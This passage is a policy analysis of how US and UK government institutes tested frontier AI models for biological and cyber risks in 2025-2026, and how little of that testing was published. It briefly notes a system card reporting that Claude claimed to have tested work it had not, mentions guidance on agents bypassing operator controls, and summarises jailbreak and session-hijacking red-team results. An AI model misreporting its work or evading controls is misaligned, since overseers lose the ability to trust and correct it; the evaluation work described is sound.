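The governments released even less. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is three paragraphs long, refers to "security issues" and directs readers to the companies' posts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is similarly brief. It confirms that the testers saw non-public tools and safeguard details but gives no findings, and neither document mentions biology.

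Withholding the working jailbreaks, the lists of prohibited requests and the filter designs was reasonable, since an attacker could use them. Publishing a count of the universal jailbreaks found at the start and end of the work would have been much less risky. Because the governments left the details to the companies, the public learned about official findings only from the firms whose products had the flaws, and those firms had a reason to choose examples they had already dealt with.

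### Staff and money

Neither the June announcement nor the Action Plan sets a budget or staffing level for CAISI. The White House recommended that federal agencies, including CAISI, prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but it did not mention recruiting biologists.

The September accounts suggest that CAISI's strengths lay in machine learning and cybersecurity. NIST described its scientists as experts in those fields. OpenAI described CAISI's team in similar terms but said the British team combined skill in attacking AI systems with expertise in biosecurity. These descriptions concern particular projects, so CAISI may have had biologists working on other tests or borrowed them through the TRAINS Taskforce.

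CAISI's most detailed public success in this period was also in computer security. Its testers combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack on the model itself and took over a user's session in about half their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

### Biology in the assessments of foreign models

CAISI published its first large comparison of American and Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 sets of tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's summary does not report results for biological requests separately or estimate how much the models could help someone make a weapon.

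CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered little biology. The model scored 74% and 90% on two general science tests that mix biology with physics and chemistry. The American models in the comparison had similar scores, but neither test measures laboratory planning or misuse. Overall, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models.

By July 2026, CAISI was also testing a Chinese model's biological safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some of them would not have helped an attacker.

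CAISI disclosed that its private hacking set contained 30 requests and named the kinds of activity they covered. For biology, it disclosed only that the questions were "sensitive" and that it had measured compliance and detail but not accuracy. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would therefore have looked more dangerous than one that gave correct but less detailed ones.

For an open-weight model like Z.ai's GLM-5.2, safeguards also matter less than what the model knows and can do, because people who run their own copy can remove its refusals, as CAISI acknowledged. CAISI measured the model's hacking capabilities but published no equivalent result for biological weapons.

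CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If the same holds for biology, officials who tested GPT-5.2 had the kind of "preview" the Action Plan discusses, about six months before anyone could download a model with similar capabilities. But overall ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, so confirming this would require testing both models specifically on biology.

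### Did the change narrow testing or protect it?

In a second article, Carvao described the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MeriTalk later reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, which suggests that more than the name changed.

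The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more optimistic. In a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it credited the survival of the institute's "core mission" to support from both parties, industry and the public. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as a hub of technical expertise and listed biosecurity among its subjects. The mandate also survived the centre's next change of name. In November 2026, NIST still described the centre's work in almost the same words, with "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI".

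Those who expected testing to continue have the better case for biology. The administration had promised to undo Biden's AI policy and could easily have closed the institute, but the emphasis on security and foreign rivals gave it a reason to keep the institute open. The new mandate explicitly included biosecurity, and developers gave government testers deeper access in 2025 than either government had previously described.

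Carvao's criticism is stronger on public accountability. In late 2024, US AISI published biological results for two named American models within weeks of their release. CAISI's own account of the 2025 safeguard tests includes no results. The administration's priorities can't fully explain this, because the UK institute disclosed just as little about the same work and had withheld its biological findings on Claude and o1 while Biden was still in office. Deeper access may discourage publication, since testers who know how a company's safeguards work have more information they can't safely reveal.

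## What is withheld from publication, and what company reports reveal

CAISI and the UK institute rarely publish biological results for a named model, so outsiders have to look for mentions of their tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. The developer decides how much to include about government tests. The cards usually give far more detail about tests that the company ran itself or paid a contractor to run.

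### Government tests in four system cards

The table compares the cards for four releases. The ChatGPT agent column also draws on OpenAI's account of September 2025.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | US AISI and the UK institute | UK institute, on safeguards | CAISI and the UK institute | None named in the biology chapter |
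| Before release? | Yes | Yes, from May | Yes | Not stated |
| Length | Not stated | Part of work that ran from May to August and also covered GPT-5 | CAISI had one week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming; UK not stated | Not stated |
| Version | Not stated | Some protections removed | Probably an earlier version without refusals | Not stated |
| Government's biological finding | None | Flaws in the safeguards; none in the chapter on capabilities | None given separately | None in the biology chapter |
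| Said to be withheld | A few passages of Anthropic's internal report, even from the two institutes | Safeguard details that could help attackers | NNSA's nuclear results; a few passages of the internal report | Biological sequences used in a contractor's tests |

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested the model for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It said their independent assessments gave "a more thorough understanding of potential risks", but it did not disclose what they had found.

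The card for Claude Opus 4.5 is more specific. CAISI examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and propose creative ideas for biological threats. Anthropic wrote that red-teamers had used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which presumably applies to CAISI too. The entry on CAISI includes no finding, but the preceding entry, on a private expert who spent two days on similar questions, does. Unlike earlier models, Claude produced some creative ideas that the expert considered credible for enhancing a biological threat.

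Anthropic concluded that red-teaming by "various third parties" showed some increase in risk, but not enough to require stronger protections. If CAISI was one of those parties, readers can't tell whether it agreed.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes capability tests by SecureBio, the national security contractor Signature Science, and seven individual experts. Its chapter on capabilities contains no government results. But two months later, OpenAI said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. Either CAISI did not test this model's biological capabilities, or OpenAI did not include the results in that chapter.

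The UK institute worked on ChatGPT agent's safeguards. OpenAI described this work as an ongoing collaboration rather than a test tied to one launch, so a system card published on launch day could report only part of it. VentureBeat called the institute's access to the agent's internal reasoning "unprecedented".

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards. In the system card's chapter on chemical and biological risks, Anthropic names the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics among its partners, but no government tester. The omission is weak evidence that no government tested the model, because earlier cards contained little about tests that certainly took place.

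Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for US government review and called the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the company has to release the results of such a review, or even say whether the company took part.

Developers sometimes feature government tests prominently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute under separate headings, both in the section on hacking.

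### What stays private, and who sees it

These cards tend to omit the same kinds of material. The right-hand column of the next table combines what developers disclose about access with what each task must have required.

| Material | What a card usually includes | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The number of questions and their general subject | The specialists who wrote them, staff who run the test and sometimes other developers |
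| Grading rules | The type of marking and the score that would cause concern | Test writers, graders and some company staff |
| Pathogens concerned | How many, or a broad category | Test writers, red-teamers and some company staff |
| Elicitation methods (ways of getting a model's best performance) | The tools, time and number of attempts allowed | Company staff and outside evaluators |
| Raw transcripts | General remarks on strengths and weaknesses | Company staff and contractors who review them |
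| The government's written conclusion | Usually nothing | Officials, and the developer if the agency shares it |

Test material withheld from the public can still circulate among competing developers. The major developers get SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. Deloitte wrote 33 questions on biological weapons for Anthropic and tried them on people with three levels of training, so Deloitte's staff and the outside graders also know the questions.

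Testers sometimes withhold information from the developer too. Dyno gave Claude 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and asked which would assemble correctly. Claude submitted its predictions to Dyno's system once, and Dyno scored them against its own measurements. NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its nuclear tests with Anthropic, so the company may not know which of Claude's answers worried the agency.

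Officials don't see everything a company has. Anthropic promised CAISI and the UK institute a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report on Claude Opus 4.5 but did not explain what it would remove. OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Its safety advisers had used the full report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient.

The difference in disclosure between biology and other subjects is clearest in transcripts. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reproduces passages from engineering sessions in which Claude claimed to have tested something it hadn't, so readers can judge the mistakes for themselves. For biology, the card reports that the model made overoptimistic plans and recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors, but it includes no exchanges. It also reports that five teams in a trial about catastrophic scenarios all chose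 the same class of biological agent, but doesn't name it.

### Four reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason to withhold material is that it could help an attacker. Examples include a working jailbreak and a transcript in which a model without safeguards explains how to make a pathogen. Many test questions also qualify, since a well-chosen question can reveal which step is difficult. Naming the agent that five teams chose independently would also be unwise, because it would amount to a recommendation.

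The danger of publishing details doesn't justify withholding a short conclusion. Anthropic published its private expert's opinion that Claude had credible ideas for enhancing a biological threat, without describing the ideas, and a similar statement from CAISI would have been no more dangerous.

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because models may find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI found evidence of this when it rewrote 108 public questions about laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, had scored 43% with web access and without its safeguards. The score fell after OpenAI did more to stop the model from finding answers.

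Keeping questions private reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the answers may already be public. Faculty, a British AI company, helped Anthropic write tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens, and Claude Opus 4 and other models got very high scores on some of them by searching the scientific literature or recalling it from training.

The argument also weakens as a test ages. In May 2025 Anthropic considered SecureBio's virology test "saturated", because even an older Claude model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% a year later. A test that every new model passes can still track progress, but it is little use as a warning. Its owners could release the questions that aren't hazardous and let outside virologists judge whether the test ever measured anything important.

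Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold the details of a filter or the exact prompts that improve a model's performance, but not the conditions of a test, which developers often publish anyway. For one of Dyno's tasks, designing RNA sequences, Anthropic disclosed that each model had eight attempts, with two hours of computing time and up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

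The conditions of a test can matter as much as the score. On SecureBio's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when credited with the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a real attacker couldn't tell which answer was correct. That choice is reasonable, but readers can assess it only because the system card explains it.

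Classified threat information is the last of the usual reasons for withholding details. It fully justifies withholding NNSA's nuclear questions and probably most of its results. It is less convincing for CAISI, whose mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. Even if CAISI used secret intelligence from another agency to choose its biological questions, it could usually safely publish a general conclusion about the model.

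None of these reasons explains why the system card for Claude Opus 4 omits the length of the government tests or the version tested. Officials may also worry that a published finding could look like approval. The UK institute refuses to call any system safe, and a company might treat "no serious concerns" as an endorsement. But a company can already gain some credibility by announcing that governments tested its model, and publishing a conclusion with clear limits would make the results harder to exaggerate.

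### Whether outsiders can check the conclusions

Scientists can't repeat most of these tests, which is how they would normally check a surprising result. They would need both the questions and the version of the model with reduced safeguards, which may come from an earlier stage of training than the product on sale.

Even an evaluator with access to a model can have trouble getting a stable version of it. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two private question sets, the model apparently changed. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations, began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and scored below o3. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, so readers know to distrust those scores. Readers can't tell whether something similar happened during CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5.

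A second evaluator with the same access can partly substitute for public replication. SecureBio argues for standard tests run in the same configuration, so that scores can be compared across models. At present, even results on tests from the same source can be hard to compare. OpenAI reports a human average of 40% on a set of SecureBio virology questions, while Anthropic reports 22.1% on a version that requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI's higher figure may reflect easier scoring or different questions, so comparing the two companies' results directly could be badly misleading.

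#### Selective quotation

SecureBio also notes that companies often decide what outside evaluators test, and that nobody requires the companies to act on the findings. The companies then choose which findings to quote. Anthropic refers to "various third parties," which groups together evaluators who may have disagreed, and Altman called the review of Astra "productive" without saying whether it found a problem.

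Press coverage can make company reports harder to interpret by simplifying them. OpenAI reported in its system card for ChatGPT agent that biological red-teamers had submitted 16 attacks that exceeded its internal risk thresholds. It said it had either fixed the problem or decided, on review, that the content was allowed. VentureBeat wrote that "each finding" had given engineers what they needed to write and release fixes, which leaves out the possibility that some of the content was allowed. Readers can correct this by checking the card, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many of the 16 it fixed or whether the allowed content was really harmless.

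The companies do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that experts considered Mythos 5 the strongest model they had tested, and that several had received help they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. OpenAI published SecureBio's view that ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at identifying ways to cause the most harm with the least effort. This makes wholesale concealment unlikely, but a government still needs to publish its own conclusion, because selective quotation is hardest to detect when a company is candid about most things.

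#### Disputing a threshold

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections. For Claude Opus 4.5, the evidence included a trial in which people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as an important signal if people using Claude scored more than twice as high as those with only the internet, or if their protocols averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

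Claude's users averaged 0.668, with 5.8 critical failures. They scored 1.97 times as much as the other group, which must therefore have averaged about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.333, the ratio would have passed two. The written account gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, and a small trial could easily have produced a ratio above or below two.

Anthropic had other evidence, and it called its limits highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, so the decision may well have been right. But an independent opinion would have been particularly useful in a case this close, and CAISI had tested the same model for similar abilities.

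Secrecy matters less when a company already treats its model as dangerous, because outsiders then have little reason to demand proof that it is. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, a capability it calls CB-1, and applies the corresponding protections. It did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Outsiders may still ask whether the protections work.

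A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 does not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence against that conclusion came from an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Every team had the model, and two of the three teams led by general biologists beat all three led by specialists.

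Readers of that description can see that the exercise had no teams working without the model, so it can't show whether the model removed the specialists' advantage or whether they had one for this task in the first place. The graders also only estimated that the 16 hours' work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. This criticism supports Anthropic's decision, but readers can't make a similar criticism, in either direction, of a government test whose design and result are both unpublished.

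Specialist reviewers of the documents face the same limit. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but did not set out to test the models. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's forum post on OpenAI's safety claims, called a possible claim by the company to have met its own security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The remark was about protecting the model from theft, but it applies equally to a threshold decision based on private evidence.

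#### Publishing methods and summary scores

A developer or government can publish the design of a test without publishing its questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM, a checklist of the details that outside readers need to judge a test. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society helped write the checklist. The paper notes that developers sometimes test models under serious time pressure before release, which makes mistakes more likely and outside review more useful.

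Readers who know how a test was designed can sometimes spot bias in its results without seeing the questions. To compare ChatGPT agent with o3, SecureBio picked ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Because SecureBio chose questions on which o3 did badly, the comparison exaggerates the agent's overall advantage.

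Published scores also let readers find errors. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card states that the model outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two long virology tasks, but it lists scores of 0.845 and 0.912 for Opus and 0.89 and 0.88 for Sonnet, so the Opus score on the first task is lower. Either the comparison or one of the numbers is wrong, and Anthropic could correct it without revealing anything about viruses.

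A score is much more useful with a margin of error. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval shows that the benefit was real in that setting but its size is uncertain. By contrast, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.524 on the unusual biology questions as a slight improvement on an earlier model's 0.488. Its card for Claude Opus 4 had given a margin of 0.08 on the same test. If the margin was still about that size, the improvement could be due to chance.

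A confidence interval can also make a result look more certain than it is if it covers only one kind of uncertainty. OpenAI's intervals mainly reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same question. The company warned that they may be too narrow for small question sets, because a different set might have been harder or easier.

Developers and governments can also publish in advance which findings would change their conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for uplift studies, including whether a model gives detailed instructions for doing or assembling something. If CAISI used such published criteria, it could state which ones a model had met and keep the evidence private. Outsiders would still have to trust CAISI's judgment of whether a model met the criteria, but they could dispute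 the criteria themselves and notice if CAISI changed them.

These measures don't fully replace access to the questions. A method can look sound even when half the questions contain mistakes, and a hidden marking scheme can reward the wrong thing. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below earlier models and below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that the marking scheme credits, and did not consider the model less capable. This is plausible, but only someone with the model's answers and the marking scheme can check it.

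### DualChem, a partly public test

Scale AI, which builds tests and testing tools for AI systems, published DualChem in October 2026, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the American centre. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but disclosure raises much the same problems there as in biology.

The 600 questions cover areas such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. They are realistic questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the data private, but described the test and ran it on roughly 30 models. According to FedScoop, models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

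With this many questions, the best models' lead is unlikely to be luck. The 67% score is harder to interpret because FedScoop's account gives no human score for comparison, and a trained chemist might score much higher or much lower.

Scale's findings about how cautiously the models answered may be more useful than the accuracy figures. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even after recognising that someone might misuse the information. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Developers can test their own models for this without seeing Scale's questions. But the finding depends on the experts' risk ratings, and developers can't check whether those were sensible.

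The arrangement also gives a private company considerable influence over an official test. Scale sells testing infrastructure to private customers and governments, so it may do business with developers whose models it assesses. Publishing the raters' qualifications, how often they agreed and a few retired questions would help outsiders judge the result with little risk to security.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, but that the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. A biological version would be a clear improvement on a system card that mentions a week of testing but gives no result. However, DualChem's published scores come from Scale, and a biological test on the same terms could show which models have the most knowledge while leaving CAISI's own view of the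 danger unpublished.

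## New agreements, new orders and fewer public reports, 2026

When Scale published DualChem in October 2026, the American centre had not released a model assessment for about three months, although it had gained access to more developers' models in May. Between June and December, President Trump issued two major directives on AI and security and signed an accord with six companies, and his officials wrote a secret testing framework. Few of these documents mention biology, and none of the published ones orders a classified biological test.

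### The May agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that made at least five developers whose models it could evaluate before release. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. Only a handful of the evaluations have full public reports, and NIST did not disclose how many covered biology.

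The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. An Energy Department biologist with a clearance could presumably test a Google model in a secure facility without the department first negotiating its own contract with Google. This could save weeks, which matters when a developer is about to release a model.

The centre's leadership was less stable than the announcement suggested. In April the White House had asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials thought this stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, spoke for the centre when it announced the May agreements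 but left soon afterwards, which MeriTalk counted as the second change of leadership in three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The announcement apparently didn't stay online for long, because White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order, according to the same Wall Street Journal report. The announcement was missing from NIST's list of AI news in mid-November, but this is only weak evidence that it was removed. The list also left out the centre's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which NIST had certainly published. Removing the announcement wouldn't cancel the agreements, and there are no reports that any of the companies withdrew.

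### An order about hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to produce two things by 1 August.

One was a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting White House advisers and the government's cybersecurity agency. The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order explicitly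 doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

The order does not mention biology. Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the cybersecurity agency) lead the work. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The order does not name the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, although both could be among the "other agencies" with which the lead departments must coordinate.

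Because the threshold depends on hacking, a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This may seldom matter for general-purpose models, since those that lead in one field are usually among the best in the other. It matters more for specialised biological models, which design proteins or DNA and can't hack. Biden's 2023 order set a separate, lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and Trump's order has no equivalent.

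Once the NSA has designated a model, however, the order provides for "access", subject to appropriate conditions on use, confidentiality and nondisclosure, and doesn't restrict officials to testing the model's hacking ability. If the developer agreed, officials could run biological question sets and agent tasks in the same 30 days. That is more than four times as long as the week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.5, but too short for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', which gave participants eight weeks. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

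### A new national security memorandum

Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that had set tasks and deadlines for classified biological testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The new memorandum mostly concerns how military and intelligence agencies buy, secure and use AI. Its 15 addressees include the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security but not those of Commerce or Health and Human Services.

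The public text assigns no biological testing, but four of its provisions could bear on it:

- A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due by 3 September.
- The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels".
- Officials had to plan an AI test range for national security uses, which they could build only if Congress provided the money.
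- The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

The testing methods and the test range seem intended mainly for AI systems that the government will use. Testers of such a system want to know whether it works reliably and resists tampering, which has little to do with whether it would help a terrorist grow a virus. The intelligence provision is more relevant to biological risk. An agency could reasonably read it as covering a secret assessment of how much a Chinese model helps with biological weapons, but the provision would give the agency no reason to test an American model.

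The public part of NSPM-11 does not mention biology, which is weak evidence that the subject had become a lower priority. The classified annex may contain new biological tasks, but Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex and still set out its biological tasks in the public text.

Another provision of NSPM-11 could affect which models agencies can test. It requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to stop the military from using an AI system it depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". A department that stopped buying from Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for certain purposes, could therefore keep testing the company's models under such an exception.

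### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The centre was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House spokeswoman it quoted neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

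NIST published again within six weeks. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST announced the results on 17 July in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The full document is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. On 23 July CAISI and the UK institute released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

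CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment compared biological safeguards in Chinese and American models. CAISI tested the American models with their public protections switched on, so it published a small biological result about American products in what it presented as a study of a Chinese model. The rates appear only in charts.

The document also shows that CAISI's access was limited, at least in this case. CAISI tested hacking and general ability using versions of Claude and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off, but it tested no version with the trained refusals removed. Such refusals could distort a test of weapons-related biology, though they don't affect a mathematics score.

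The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

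The two institutes published this a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before the deadline its developer had set for letting anyone download it. The timing was useful because nobody can recall a model once people have copies, and a biological result would have been valuable then for the same reason. The institutes said the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of hacking tests, so they may not have been able to test its biological capabilities properly before the download date.

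No assessments followed the two in July. If the halt was meant to last only until agencies had carried out the executive order, publication should have resumed in August, when the testing framework was ready. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, but its news list in mid-November showed no later model assessment. On 24 November, the centre's own page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under news and updates. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

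The centre still published guidance. In October, it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency for incidents in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The practices are useful to anyone testing a model with reduced safeguards, but they contain no findings about particular models.

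Publication of assessments therefore resumed briefly in July, but only for Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the halt and later reimposed it, or they may have made two exceptions. Exceptions would have been easy to justify because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it had no confidential access to protect, and because comparing American models with foreign ones is part of its mandate. Reports on unreleased American models would have raised the concerns about secrets that the executive order was written to address.

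### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the measures testers would use were also secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which matches the order. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still confidential and that the White House had not indicated when it might release it.

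The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The framework is an arrangement with private companies, whose staff have to know its terms to take part, so officials may have withheld it without classifying it. If so, they could release most of it without declassifying it first. They could keep the benchmarks and the NSA's threshold secret and still publish how long reviews last, which subjects they cover and what happens after a worrying result.

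Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review, but neither he nor the government has said publicly whether the review covered biology. The order gave reviewers a reason to look only at hacking. But Altman also said it was important to engage closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity, and it had tested earlier OpenAI models for biological capabilities.

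CAISI therefore probably tested Astra's biological abilities under its own agreement with OpenAI rather than under the new framework, though this is a guess from past practice. If the guess is wrong, the government let the most prominent American release of the year go ahead without checking those abilities, and the public cannot tell which happened.

### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

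1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor to assess the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor.

Under the accord, biology is thus something for companies to monitor rather than for the government to test. The auditor's job is also narrower than an evaluator's. An auditor could confirm that a biological filter is running and catches what it was designed to catch. Learning how much the model would help someone who got past the filter would require a capability evaluation, which the accord's third layer doesn't mention.

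The accord and the testing agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the developers in CAISI's announced agreements. The accord does not require companies to give government testers access to their models.

On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and set dates for some of the commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The White House statement quoted by CNA emphasised stopping models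 from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA also mentions a discussion of cryptography but none of biology.

### New names and new reporting lines

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. By October, CAISI was using the name CAISSI, but its tasks were the same.

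The Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, may matter more. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this coordinating group with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports directly to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

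None of the four leaders runs a health, energy or scientific agency, and the force's announced work is coordination and consultation, not testing. The force could still influence biological testing, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that hold information about would-be attackers, and the report could recommend that someone take up the classified biological work that NSM-25 had assigned.

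In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew of the conversations. Such an arrangement could change who decides whether the centre may publish a finding, though the centre would legally remain part of the Commerce Department.

### What authority remains for classified biological tests

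No published order now requires any agency to run a classified biological evaluation of an AI model, but this doesn't mean that such evaluations are forbidden.

| Source of authority in late 2026 | Does it cover biology? | Does it cover classified tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned | Yes, for hacking |
| NSPM-11, public text | Not mentioned | Yes, for testing methods in general |
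| NSPM-11, classified annex | Not known | Possibly |
| CAISSI's mandate | Yes | It leads unclassified tests and can help other agencies with theirs |
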